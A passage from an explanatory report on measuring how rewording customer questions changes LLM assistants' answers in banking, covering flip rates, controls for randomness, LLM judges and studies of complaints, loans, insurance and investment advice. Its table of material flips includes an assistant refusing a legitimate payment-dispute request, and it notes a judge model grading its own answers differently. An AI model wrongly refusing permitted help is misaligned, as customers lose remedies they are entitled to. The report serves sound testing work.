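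Errica and colleagues tested four models on five datasets, with 30 rewordings of the instructions for each. One task was to sort questions by the kind of answer they called for, such as a person or a number. The ten questions on which Llama 3 was most sensitive to rewording all asked for a date. The researchers added a sentence to the instructions saying that dates count as numbers, and correct classifications of those ten questions rose from 152 of 300 to 259 of 300. They tried the fix on the same questions that had suggested it, so the gain on new questions may be smaller. Still, the example shows that a bank could use sensitivity, which can be measured without an answer key, to decide what its experts should look at first.

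### Separating wording from chance

Like the measures of disagreement above, sensitivity can't distinguish the effect of wording from random variation. Errica and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token, to zero. But many live applications use a higher temperature.

In the same-prompt control, the tester measures this random variation by sending the same prompt several times and counting how often the replies disagree. If replies disagree in 8% of pairs when the wording differs and in 3% when it is identical, the change in wording accounts for about 5 percentage points.

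The subtraction has an exact meaning for yes-or-no answers. Suppose one wording gets a yes with probability *p* and another with probability *q*. One run of each will disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs of the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), which average p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). The difference is:

[p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)] − [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

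The 5 points are therefore the average squared gap between the two wordings' probabilities. The formula also shows that the tester should rerun both the seed and the variants, because some wordings may produce more random variation than others.

Two different assistants can produce the same 8% and 3%. With one, the two wordings always get opposite answers in 5% of pairs, and chance causes the remaining disagreements in the other pairs. With another, in about 13% of pairs, one wording always gets "free" and the other gets it in only 38% of runs. The bank can distinguish these cases only by running each wording several times and looking at the results for individual questions.

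It also needs enough comparisons. With 100 independent pairs of each kind, the 95% confidence interval around the 5 points runs from about −1 to 11, so the wording may have no effect. With 1,000 pairs of each kind, the interval runs from 3 to 7.

The control has to run through the whole application, including the document search. If the system stores and reuses its answers, like the one described in the InfoQ article, it would return the stored answer whenever the tester repeated a question. The control would then show no random variation, and the tester would attribute every difference to the wording. Testers should switch off this storage for the control or empty it between runs.

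*Interpreting the Interpreter* (Collodel, 2026), a study of European Central Bank press conferences, shows how a test can mix the two sources of variation. Collodel used Gemini 2.5 Flash to simulate 30 traders who read a transcript and forecast interest rates over three periods, then used the spread of their forecasts to predict how much disagreement there would be in real markets. Because the model chose its tokens partly at random, the same transcript produced a different spread on each run.

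To measure this, Collodel calculated reliability, the share of the variation in the results that comes from real differences between press conferences:

G(R) = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within / R)

Here σ²_between is the variance between conferences, σ²_within is the variance between runs on the same conference, and *R* is the number of runs averaged. A single run had a reliability between 0.1 and 0.5, depending on the interest rate. Averaging ten runs raised it to about 0.75.

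Collodel then tested 15 variations of the prompt on 30 randomly chosen conferences. Ten made minor changes, such as replacing "trading decision" with "investment choice", and five changed the language more substantially. Reliability across the 15 variations was 0.655 for the three-month rate, 0.595 for the two-year rate and 0.548 for the ten-year rate.

Each prompt variation ran only once per conference, so the differences between answers reflect randomness as well as wording. Collodel acknowledges this and treats the reliability figures as lower bounds. The randomness can't be subtracted using the earlier test, because rerunning a single prompt gave lower reliability than changing the wording did. In a like-for-like comparison, changing the wording shouldn't give higher reliability, since it adds any effect of wording to the same randomness. The most likely explanation is that the 30 conferences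 differed from the full set of 293. Running each variation twice on the same 30 conferences would have taken 900 model calls instead of 450 and allowed separate estimates of the two effects.

### Robustness scores from identical inputs

The accounting firm PwC tested two banks' applications by repeating identical inputs, without changing the wording. The tests were part of a pilot programme run by the AI Verify Foundation in Singapore.

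The first was an internal chatbot at UOB, a Singapore bank, that answers staff questions about companies' public documents, such as sustainability reports. The robustness test plan includes running "the same or similar questions" several times, but the description of the actual test covers only identical prompts. For yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, PwC calculated a stability metric, the share of responses that match the most common answer, which equals 1 minus the variation ratio. For questions that required reasoning, it calculated how similar the responses' embeddings were.

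At Standard Chartered, PwC tested a tool that drafts emails to wealthy clients from their account data and the bank's view of the markets. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the robustness score was the similarity between several drafts generated from the same inputs. PwC also tried unusual client profiles, but the score didn't measure the effect of rewording the inputs.

Both scores measure random variation, but neither measures how the application handles rewording. An assistant that always answered "free" to a seed question and "1% charge" to its paraphrase would get a perfect stability score on each question.

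The omission matters less for these two applications than it would for a customer chatbot, because UOB's staff pick their prompts from a library and Standard Chartered's tool takes its inputs from the bank's own systems. UOB also faced a practical obstacle to testing different wordings, since someone had to paste each prompt into the chatbot by hand. Still, a manager who reads that a tool has passed a robustness test could easily assume the test covered different wordings.

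### Comparing free-text answers

All of the measures above require testers to judge whether two answers differ in substance, which is easy for a yes or a no and much harder for three paragraphs about a loan. Testers mainly use three methods to make this judgment.

The most precise method is to extract the decisions from each reply and compare those. For a question about early repayment, the fields might be whether a charge applies, how much it is, when it applies and what the customer has to do. Software can then detect that "1%" and "2%" differ and record which part of the answer changed. However, someone has to define the fields for each type of question, and the comparison misses anything without a field, such as a warning that interest continues to build up. It is safer to let the assistant reply as usual and extract the fields afterwards, because instructing it to reply in fields changes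 the prompt, and with it the behaviour under test.

Embedding similarity needs no fields. It is the cosine of the angle between the two replies' vectors, *u* and *v*:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The result is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. A simplified version, in which the vectors count words, shows how the score can mislead. "You may repay this loan early without a fee" has nine words, and adding "not" after "may" makes ten. The two sentences share nine words, so their similarity is 9/√(9 × 10), or 0.95, although they give opposite answers. "There's no charge for early repayment" agrees with the original but shares only the word "early" with it, so its similarity is 0.14. Real embedding models account for synonyms and give the second pair a much higher score. But the first two sentences have the same topic and almost the same words, so they can easily pass a threshold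 like the 0.8 that Cho and colleagues used. In a 200-word email, a single "not" has even less effect on the score. Embedding similarity is therefore a poor way to detect a changed decision, though it can show that two drafts cover different subjects.

An LLM judge can read both replies and decide whether a customer might act differently on them. It copes with synonyms and negation better than a similarity score, but it makes its own mistakes, and these enter the result. If the true rate of disagreement is *t*, and the judge misses a share *u* of real differences and wrongly reports a difference in a share *f* of matching pairs, the reported rate is:

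t(1 − u) + (1 − t)f

Suppose the judge misses 10% of real differences and raises a false alarm on 2% of matching pairs. The 8% disagreement across wordings would be measured as 9.0%, and the 3% from the same-prompt control as 4.6%. The gap shrinks only from 5 points to 4.4, because most of the false alarms cancel out. They cancel only if the judge errs at the same rates on both sets of pairs. Replies to different wordings probably vary more in style than replies to identical wording, so the judge may raise more false alarms on them and make the effect of wording look larger than it is.

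A bank can measure these error rates by having people compare a sample of replies from both sets. At Standard Chartered, PwC checked the judge's ratings of some of the email drafts against experts' ratings. The bank can also show the judge each pair twice, with the order of the replies reversed the second time. If the verdict changes, a person should decide that pair.

The choice of judge can also affect how sensitive a model appears to be to the prompt template. *Flaw or Artifact?* used two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to grade seven models' answers to school science questions under 12 prompt templates. For six of the seven, the spread in accuracy between templates was about the same under either judge. The seventh was Gemini 2.0 Flash itself. The standard deviation of its accuracy was 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini graded its answers and 0.020, four times as large, when it graded its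 own.

### How much of the sensitivity comes from scoring

Researchers disagree about how much sensitivity remains once testers correct the scoring faults described earlier. The most striking case in *Flaw or Artifact?* is Gemma-2, a small model from Google. Its accuracy on the same science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The scoring software compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options. When an LLM judge scored the model's written answers instead, the standard deviation fell to 0.005.

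Rankings also became steadier, with the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. The problem was poor scoring rules, since rule-based scores were about as stable as the judge's on a mathematics benchmark where the software could recognize equivalent expressions. The researchers conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation.

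Their own check by human annotators supports a weaker conclusion. The annotators graded answers to 50 questions from each of six benchmarks, under all 12 templates. On 73% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong. The researchers present this as further evidence of stability, but on the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, that share was 48%.

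The two readings are compatible. If each of the 12 templates had an independent 2.6% chance of producing an odd result, 27% of questions would be affected, since 1 − 0.974¹² is about 0.27. A chance of 2.6% hardly moves a model's average accuracy, especially if some changes are improvements. The standard deviation of accuracy measures how much a benchmark score depends on the template. A bank needs to know how many questions have a wording that leads to a wrong answer, and the 27% is closer to that. This figure may understate the share of questions whose answers change, because it doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another. The templates also varied the instructions and answer format, but not the wording of the questions, which is what customers mostly vary.

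Shimgekar, Goyal and colleagues (2026) found in *Prompt PerturbAItions* that the required length of the answer also matters. They added one word to each of 900 questions on science, arithmetic and academic subjects. The word was polite ("please"), random ("banana") or an insult of varying strength. Seven models first had to answer in one token. Accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount in 24 of the 35 comparisons between questions with one type of added word and the unaltered questions. Adding a random word lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59% to 46%.

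When the models could answer freely, only 4 of the 35 drops were significant, and 35 tests at the 5% level would produce one or two significant drops by chance. The same random words lowered Gemini's accuracy only from 79% to 78%. A model that must answer in one token can't work through the question first, so a small shift in its probabilities directly affects the answer.

In a bank's system, a component that returns a single label, such as an intent classifier, may be more sensitive to stray words than the chat model that writes the full reply, so the bank should test the two separately. But the study by Shimgekar and colleagues doesn't show that free-form answers are stable under paraphrase. They added words without rephrasing the questions, most of their models were small, and they compared average accuracy, which can stay level while many individual answers change.

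### When the average stays the same

*FinForesight* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found this same pattern in financial forecasts. The study tested deep research systems, which search for documents, read them and reason in several steps before answering, and part of it examined how stable their forecasts were. The systems predicted what figures companies would report and how share prices would react to events such as earnings announcements, for markets in mainland China, Hong Kong and the US. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, each with two different research frameworks. They chose older models, which are now well behind the best, so that they could check the forecasts against events that had already happened.

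Rewording each question without changing its meaning or the available evidence materially changed 17% to 24% of the predictions, depending on the combination of model and framework. A change counted as material if the predicted direction reversed or a predicted figure moved by more than a set tolerance. Small numerical edits, such as a different number of decimal places or an equivalent unit, changed 7% to 9%. Rewording had the largest effect on GPT-4.1-mini's forecasts of Hong Kong companies' results, changing 35% of them. Yet in all four combinations the average score moved by less than 0.003, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

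Liu and colleagues compared each variant with a single response to the original question and don't describe repeating the original prompt as a control, so random variation probably caused some of the changes. The numerical edits can serve as a rough substitute because each also required a new run. If random variation affected both kinds of variant equally, it changed no more than 7% to 9% of predictions, and the rewording accounts for roughly another 10 to 15 percentage points. This is only an estimate because the paper defines separate tolerances for the two kinds of change.

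The average stayed level because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. If *b* is the share of answers that go from right to wrong and *c* is the share that go from wrong to right, accuracy changes by *c* − *b*, while *b* + *c* of the answers switch between right and wrong. In the earlier example of a model that missed a different 20 of 100 questions under each of two wordings, *b* and *c* are both 20%.

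The researchers interpret the stable scores as evidence that the models understand the task, but the scores alone can't support this. A forecaster who tossed a coin would also get about half of the forecasts right each time, even though half of them would change on every attempt. The models' accuracy on events that hadn't yet happened, which the study also measured, is much better evidence of understanding.

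An investor who holds hundreds of shares may not mind errors that cancel out across the portfolio, but each of a bank's customers depends on a single answer. If a customer repays a $20,000 loan early because the assistant said doing so was free, and the bank then charges 1%, that customer loses $200. An improved answer to another customer's question does not make up for that loss.

A bank should therefore report *b* and *c* separately instead of only the net change, and break them down by type of wording. Suppose half of its customers write formally and half informally, and the assistant answers 80% of each group's questions correctly. If a new version answers 90% of the formal questions correctly and 70% of the informal ones, the average is still 80%, but customers who write informally now get wrong answers three times as often as those who write formally. These figures give a wrong branch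 opening time the same weight as a wrong loan charge, so the bank also has to rank the changed answers by their consequences.

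## Changed answers on compliance questions

A flip is material if it could change a customer's rights, money or treatment, or cause the firm to break a rule. If an assistant tells one customer that a branch opens at 9:00 and another that it opens at 9:30, the worst result is usually a short wait. But if it tells one customer that they can dispute a payment and another that they can't, the second may never get their money back.

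### Six kinds of material flip

| Kind | One wording gets | Another wording gets | What could follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted to prohibited | "You can repay this loan early." | "You can't repay before year three." | The customer gives up a right. In the opposite direction, they break a term. |
| Answered to refused | "To dispute the payment, fill in this form." | "I can't help with disputes." | The customer misses the chance to dispute. |
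| Required disclosure dropped | "The rate is 0% for 12 months, then 24%." | "The rate is 0%." | The customer borrows without knowing the cost. |
| Deadline or amount changed | "You have 60 days to tell us." | "You have 90 days to tell us." | The customer reports too late. |
| Complaint no longer recognised | "I've logged your complaint." | "Sorry to hear that. Anything else?" | Nobody investigates, and the bank may miss a legal deadline to reply. |
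| Suitable to unsuitable | A savings account for a house deposit due next year | A share fund for the same deposit | The customer could lose the deposit. |

Wording is especially likely to affect whether a model recognises a complaint, because many customers complain without using the word. "I wish to complain about a fee" is easy to recognise, but "third time youve taken this, sort it out" expresses the same grievance and looks more like a request for help.

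A refusal is sometimes the right reply, as when a customer asks which of two funds to buy and the bank has no authority to give investment advice. Recommending a fund would then be a breach. Testers therefore need to record which of the two replies was wrong as well as the kind of flip.

### Two assistants with the same flip rate

The right answer to the lost-card question is $50. Suppose two assistants both answer the seed question correctly, and each changes its answer on two of the eight variants the tester kept. Both have a flip rate of 25%.

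| Variant | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Paraphrase | $50 | $50 |
| 2. Lay wording | $500, counting from Monday | $50 |
| 3. Fragment | $50 | Refers the customer to staff |
| 4. Reordered facts | $50 | $50 |
| 5. Typos | $50 | $50 |
| 6. Speech-to-text | $50 | $50 |
| 7. Mixed languages | $50 | $0 |
| 8. Irrelevant addition | $600, because the PIN was on the card | $50 |

These answers are invented, but the mistakes are plausible. Assistant A counts the two business days from the wrong event in one case and penalises carelessness in the other. A customer who accepts its answer loses $450 or $550 more than the rule allows. With Assistant B, one customer has to wait for a staff member, and another expects $600 back but gets $550.

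Comparing only the amounts would miss some material flips. Two replies might both give the amount as $50 while only one includes advice to check the next statement for other unauthorized transfers. A customer who leaves such transfers unreported for more than 60 days can face unlimited liability for later ones, so the omission could cost far more than $50.

### Weighting flips by severity

A severity-weighted rate multiplies each flip by a weight *w* between 0, for a harmless change, and 1, for the worst kind. The other symbols are the same as in the flip rate:

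Severity-weighted rate = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ d(aᵢⱼ, aᵢ₀) / nm

Suppose the bank weights each of Assistant A's mistakes at 1, the $0 answer at 0.2 and the unnecessary referral at 0.1. Assistant A then scores 2/8, or 0.25, and Assistant B scores 0.3/8, or about 0.04.

Like the flip rate, this formula can mislead if the answer to the seed is wrong. A bank with reference answers can avoid this by weighting wrong answers instead of flips. If it reports right-to-wrong and wrong-to-right changes as separate percentages, as *Same Question, Different Answers* does, it should note that the first is a percentage of the answers that started out right and the second a percentage of those that started out wrong. If 90 of 100 answers start out right and 10% of those become wrong, nine customers are harmed, while correcting half of the other ten helps only five.

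The weights are a judgement, and they can change which system looks better. Suppose that in 1,000 tests one system produces 2 severe flips and 30 mild ones, and another produces 5 of each. If a severe flip counts as much as ten mild ones, the first system is better, with a score of 50 against 55. If it counts as much as five, the second is better, with 30 against 40. No experiment can determine whether wrongly denying a fraud claim is as bad as five unnecessary referrals or ten. Dollar amounts help with some comparisons, but $450 matters more to a customer with $500 in the bank than to one with $50,000, and a missed complaint has no obvious dollar value. The bank should therefore set the weights before it sees the results, and report the number of flips of each kind alongside the weighted rate.

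Any weighted average also lets a bank offset a severe mistake by reducing mild ones. The bank can put questions for which this is unacceptable on a zero-tolerance list, where a single confirmed material flip blocks the system's release until someone finds and fixes the cause. Candidates include whether a customer can dispute an unauthorized payment and whether a message is a complaint.

The list has to be short because a person must check every failed comparison. If the list produces 500 comparisons and the LLM judge raises a false alarm on 1% of them, about five will fail even when the assistant has made no mistakes. The bank could also replace the generated answers to the listed questions with fixed text approved by its lawyers. A question's wording could then affect only whether the system recognises the question.

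### What researchers have measured

No published study appears to have measured how often rewording changes a model's answers about required disclosures, regulatory deadlines or liability for a lost card. The closest evidence from finance is about complaints, loan applications and insurance claims.

The strongest evidence comes from consumer complaints. In *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, Priest (2026) took complaints from the CFPB's public database and told two language models to rewrite each one in 36 styles, keeping every fact. The styles imitated writers of different ages, education levels, social status and places. Three systems then chose between no action, a non-monetary remedy and a monetary one. On 1,000 complaints held back for a final test, two versions of the same complaint got different decisions about a monetary remedy in 3.8% of pairs with GPT-4o-mini, 6.3% with GPT-5-mini,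 and 2.6% to 3.3% with Jev, the commercial model that gives probabilities.

These rates look low partly because the systems rarely awarded money. GPT-4o-mini awarded it for 8.6% of the versions. If 3.8% of pairs disagree, the first version gets money and the second doesn't in half of those, or 1.9% of all pairs. So when one version got money, the same question in another style would have got none about 22% of the time (1.9/8.6). For GPT-5-mini, the same calculation gives 28%.

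Random variation explains some of the disagreement. When Priest reran GPT-4o-mini on identical texts, it chose the same outcome out of three 97.2% of the time. The other 2.8% includes changes that didn't involve money, so it can't simply be subtracted from the 3.8%. Altered facts seem to explain little of the disagreement. Two other models checked a sample of the rewrites and flagged material changes of fact in 3.3% and 11.7% of them, though they often disagreed about which ones. Excluding every rewrite that either model flagged, along with any whose dollar amounts differed, lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement rate in that sample from 5.0% to only 4.7%.

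The study tested systems that decide complaints, which is a different task from recognising a complaint in a chat. Both GPT models are also small and much less capable than the best current models.

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) had seven models approve or reject 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Their software proposed features that might affect the decision, edited each application to strengthen or weaken the feature, and compared the approval rates. Gemma 3 27B approved applications that suggested proficient English 4.8 percentage points more often than versions that suggested weaker English. The gap was 3.5 points for Gemma 3 12B and 2.1 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A formal tone raised approval rates by 4.4 and 3.3 points in the two Gemma models. The paper reports no such effects for the other four models, but the software may not have tested every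 feature on every model.

These are net gaps, so the share of applications with a changed decision was at least as large. The models rarely cited the applicant's English or tone as a reason when a decision changed, so a reviewer who read only the models' explanations would probably have missed the effect. Arcuschin and colleagues used language models to edit the applications, which may have altered other details. They treat each result as a candidate for an audit, not as a finding of discrimination.

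The insurance evidence shows much larger effects, but it comes from weaker models and stranger wordings. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 short cases about policyholders' claims, such as whether a damaged GPS device counts as a car "accessory". Each case came with nine versions of the final question, such as "is he covered", "is he not covered" and "do you disagree that he is covered". Some versions reverse the correct yes-or-no answer, so the researchers converted every reply to "covered" or "not covered" before comparing them.

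Only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and case got the same judgement under all nine wordings. Two thirds of the minority judgements came from four wordings that few customers would use, three of which included negation or disagreement. Without those four, the judgements were still unanimous in only 33% of cases. GPT-4 was more consistent than most models, but about 18% of its judgements differed from its own majority, averaged over the cases. When the question was a plain yes or no, six of the models gave the same judgement in at least 127 of the 138 cases, another example of stable answers that didn't depend on the facts. The newest of the 15 models date from 2024, and most are small. The study took each judgement from the first token, so the models couldn't reason before answering.

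Models' answers to insurance questions can also change when the wording stays the same. *Towards Robust Legal Reasoning* (2025) tested several models on nine questions about a Chubb policy, repeating each question ten times. DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct answer to a question about a self-inflicted injury, that the policy didn't cover it, in only three of the ten trials.

### Yes, no or neither

The closest controlled evidence on closed answers comes from outside finance. In *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026) asked five models 200 opinion questions about technology, public policy, work and education. Each question had five paraphrases, and the models had to reply "Yes", "No" or "Neither". The researchers set the temperature to zero to limit random variation.

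DeepSeek Reasoner was the most consistent, with about 91% of its answers matching its most common answer to the same question. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were close behind at about 90%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B scored lower.

A high score on this measure can come from saying yes to almost everything. To allow for this, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement between answers to the original and to its paraphrases, *pₒ*, with the agreement expected by chance, *pₑ*:

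κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

A model whose answers agree 90% of the time has a kappa of 0.80 if it answers yes to half of all questions, because chance alone would give 50% agreement. If it answers yes to 90% of them, chance agreement rises to 82% and kappa falls to 0.44. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest kappa, 0.665, followed by Gemini at 0.642 and DeepSeek at 0.638. Llama and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.31, so a good part of their consistency may come from favouring one answer.

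Some of the changed answers may be reasonable. One question asks whether higher education should be free, and its paraphrases include whether it would be "fair" to make university accessible "without financial burden". Someone who supports grants for poorer students could say no to the first and yes to the second. The study also didn't repeat identical prompts to check for random variation, which a temperature of zero doesn't always remove. The researchers conclude that a model's design matters more than its size, but developers haven't disclosed the sizes of most of the five models, so the results can't establish this.

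The 10% is best treated as a reason for a bank to run its own test. A clear contract term removes the doubt that opinion questions leave, so answers to banking questions should be steadier. But a bank's questions may also involve dates, conditions and exceptions, which give a model more ways to go wrong.

### Customers whose wording gets worse answers

A bank can treat groups of customers unequally without knowing who belongs to them, if its model gives worse answers to the wording those groups tend to use. People with less education, or who are writing in a second language, are more likely to use lay terms, unusual phrasing or misspellings. In FailSafeQA, lay wording worsened answers more than misspelling did.

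The best evidence on second-language phrasing comes from writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) had a model translate real Chinese requests into English at different levels of fluency, then sent 5,000 of the results to 34 open models. For each dimension of fluency kept in the analysis, such as vocabulary or mechanics (spelling and punctuation), a one-point rise on a four-point scale was associated with an increase of 0.04 to 0.14 in response quality on a five-point scale. By comparison, a model ten times as large scored about 0.21 higher. One dimension, content, measures how well a request develops its ideas, so part of the difference in quality may come from missing information rather than clumsy English.

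*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that three older models were also less accurate on a test of common misconceptions when the user was described as a non-native speaker or as having little education.

Priest's study of complaints found small but real gaps between groups. Complaints written in styles associated with older, college-educated and higher-status writers got more generous remedies. On the 1,000 held-back complaints, no gap in the share of monetary awards exceeded half a percentage point. Over all 3,000 complaints, the largest gap was 0.84 points, between high-status and low-status styles with GPT-4o-mini. A bank that checked only for such gaps would miss most of the inconsistent individual decisions.

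Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before GPT-4o-mini decided it. On the three-level scale of remedies, this cut the gap between education levels by 94% and the gap between high and low status by 87%. But the rewriting didn't make individual decisions measurably more stable, and it reversed two of Jev's gaps.

Financial advice raises a harder problem because people differ in what they ask as well as how they ask it. Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Financial Advice*, had about 1,000 US adults write their own requests for advice on spending and investing. They simulated the lives of people who followed GPT-5.2's replies. Simulated wealth at age 60 was 4.1% ($46,000) lower for requests from people who got at least one of five financial literacy questions wrong. It was 5.7% lower for requests from people who hadn't recently used AI for financial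 advice, and 4.1% lower for those from women.

The researchers added "I am a man" or "I am a woman" at random to requests that didn't reveal the writer's gender, to separate the effect of what people wrote from the effect of the gender label. The model recommended a share of diversified stocks 0.96 percentage points lower for requests written by women, whichever label they carried. The label "woman" rather than "man" lowered the share by a further 0.54 points on otherwise identical requests. Only the second effect clearly comes from how the model responds to gender. The first may reflect good advice if, for instance, the women mentioned debts or a wish for safety. Lower wealth at 60 doesn't prove that the advice was worse, because the advice may have been less risky.

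### The same client with a different answer

Investment advice has to be suitable, meaning it should follow from the client's goals, circumstances and willingness to take risk. Advisers often measure that willingness with a single question, and people don't always answer it the same way twice. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) tested how this inconsistency affects advice from language models.

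The researchers used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take. Respondents chose from four answers, ranging from "substantial" risk to none, and 41% chose a different one the second time. The researchers built profiles of 800 of these households, with their age, education, income, net worth and financial assets in 2007. They sent each profile to seven models twice, changing only the risk answer from the 2007 one to the 2009 one, and asked what percentage of the household's financial assets should be in stocks.

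The table shows how far the recommended stock share moved, in percentage points. The last column is a same-prompt control on 200 of the households.

| Model | All households | Households whose answer changed | Identical prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
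| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For a household with $37,000 in financial assets, a 30-point change moves $11,100 into or out of stocks. A second experiment gave similar results without a financial crisis between the two answers. It used 171 people who had rated their willingness to take risk from 0 to 10, then rated it again six months later. The advice moved by 11 to 18 points.

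This is not a paraphrase test, because the client gave the adviser different information and the right advice may have changed too. Bakshi and colleagues did reword the prompt in a separate check on 100 households. They told the model to act as a fiduciary (an adviser who must put the client's interests first), had the client speak in the first person, or asked for a split between stocks, bonds and cash. These changes altered the average swing by −1.4 to +2.5 points, so the swing doesn't come from one particular prompt. But a rewording that raised every recommendation by 10 points would leave the swing unchanged, so this check doesn't measure how sensitive the advice itself is to wording.

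Some of the movement is legitimate, because a client who has become more cautious should get more cautious advice. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues treated each answer as the client's true attitude plus random error. If ρ is the answer's reliability and R² is the share of its variation that the client's other facts predict, a change in the answer should move the adviser's estimate of the client's attitude by a fraction:

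λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

In the survey, ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.33. If a client's age, wealth and other facts suggest level 2 but the client answers level 3, the best estimate is about 2.33.

To measure how each model would respond to an answer it fully trusted, the researchers also told the models that people almost always repeat their answer to this question. By that standard, the original advice changed 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have. This multiple depends on assumptions, including that the models believed the statement and that changes between 2007 and 2009 were mostly error. If the reliability was really 0.8, the multiple falls to between 1.3 and 1.5 for six models and close to 1 for Claude Sonnet 5.5.

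The instability also affects some clients more than others. Advice moved by 20.4 points on average for households under 40 and by 10.0 for those aged 60 and over. Younger people changed their answers more often, and the models' advice moved further when they did. Advice also moved more for poorer households, but much of that difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, income and education.

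### Steadying advice without overriding the client

Bakshi and colleagues first added a warning to the prompt that about 4 in 10 people change their answer. This cut the swing by 4.0 to 8.7 points for six of the seven models. But the warning also made the models rely more on age and move everyone towards a moderate portfolio. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%.

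The researchers' main concern is that this overrides the client. An adviser can estimate how much risk someone can afford from their age, income and savings, but only the client can say how much risk they are willing to take. If the client is truly cautious, 22% goes against their stated preference. If they chose the wrong answer by mistake, 22% may be closer to what they want, but one answer isn't enough to tell which is the case.

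Adding similar questions didn't solve the problem. In the experiment with 171 people, the researchers included each person's answers to three more questions about how likely they were to buy particular investments. This reduced the swing for six models by 1.5 to 5.4 points, but it also reduced the variation in advice across clients by about as much and lowered the recommended stock share by 5.8 to 12.1 points.

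Asking the client about the change worked much better than the warning about unreliable answers, which roughly halved the response to mistakes and deliberate changes alike. In a scripted test with 200 households, the model saw the client's previous answer and a new one that was one level higher or lower. Without a follow-up question, the recommended stock share moved by 33.5 points on average. In another version, the adviser asked which answer was right and whether any change was deliberate. If the client said the new answer was a mistake, the recommended share differed by only 1.9 points from that for a client whose answer hadn't changed. If the client said the change was deliberate, the share moved slightly more than it had without the question.

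These results are a best case, because the researchers wrote both the question and the client's clear replies. A real client might say "not sure, maybe the middle one", and a model might not ask the question at all. The study also measured recommendations, not losses or breaches of suitability rules, so it can't show how many clients the swings would harm.

A bank's assistant could also ask a clarifying question when a customer leaves out a fact that decides the answer. In the lost-card example, variant 9 doesn't say when the customer noticed the loss, and asking for the date would settle whether the limit is $50 or $500. When a question is complete but the model may misread it, as with the lay-worded variant 2, the assistant could ask the customer to confirm the dates it is relying on before it gives a figure. Nobody appears to have tested whether these questions reduce flips between paraphrases.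 Too many of them would irritate customers, so a bank might keep them for answers on its zero-tolerance list.

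## What a finite set of variants can and cannot show

A bank that tests 200 questions in 20 variants each and sees few flips will probably conclude that its assistant is robust to wording. That conclusion assumes that rewording the questions did not change their correct answers, that the variants resemble what customers type, and that the assistant rarely changed its reply. Each assumption can be wrong, and "robust" can mean two very different things.

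Even published tests can fail to meet the first premise, that the variants are valid. *Measuring Consistency in Text-based Financial Forecasting Models* (Yang, Ma and Zhang, 2023) tested models that predict share prices from earnings calls, in which executives discuss their company's results. The paper describes its alterations as preserving meaning, but one replaced "we" with the name of the most valuable company in the same industry, so a small software firm's good news could be attributed to Apple. Some models did worse than random guessing on the altered transcripts, and the changed facts may partly explain this.

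The second premise fails when the test set leaves out a kind of wording that customers use. A language model's paraphrases tend to be tidy, and a typo generator makes only the mistakes its designer thought of. If no variant came from a speech recognizer, the test doesn't measure how the model handles customers who phone.

A model can also flip few labels because it is largely insensitive to meaning. Cioboata and Bildea found that the sentiment model FinBERT kept most of its labels when they changed a key financial term to its opposite and left the rest of each sentence the same. In studies described below, other researchers restructured sentences while trying to keep their meaning, and FinBERT's label often changed. A tester who only swapped synonyms within fixed sentences could easily have judged FinBERT robust.

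### Average use and every phrasing

"The assistant is robust" can mean that the way customers phrase a question rarely changes the answer, or that no possible phrasing changes it. A finite test can support the first claim, but it can't prove the second without further assumptions.

A single question can be phrased in millions of ways. If it has ten places where the writer can choose among five wordings, such as "lost", "misplaced", "can't find", "dropped" or "left somewhere", it has 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, possible phrasings. Twenty variants cover 0.0002% of them. Testing every phrasing of this one question at one per second would take 113 days, not counting versions with typos.

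The bank doesn't need to try every phrasing to support a claim about average use. As in an opinion poll, the precision depends on the sample size and hardly at all on the population size, which here is the number of phrasings customers use. If rewording changes the answer to 20 of 1,000 randomly chosen customer queries, the rate is about 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 3%.

A simple function shows why the claim about every phrasing is different. Let T be the set of phrasings the bank has tested, and let f be an assistant that always answers correctly. Now define a second assistant, g:

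g(q) = f(q) if q is in T, and a wrong answer otherwise

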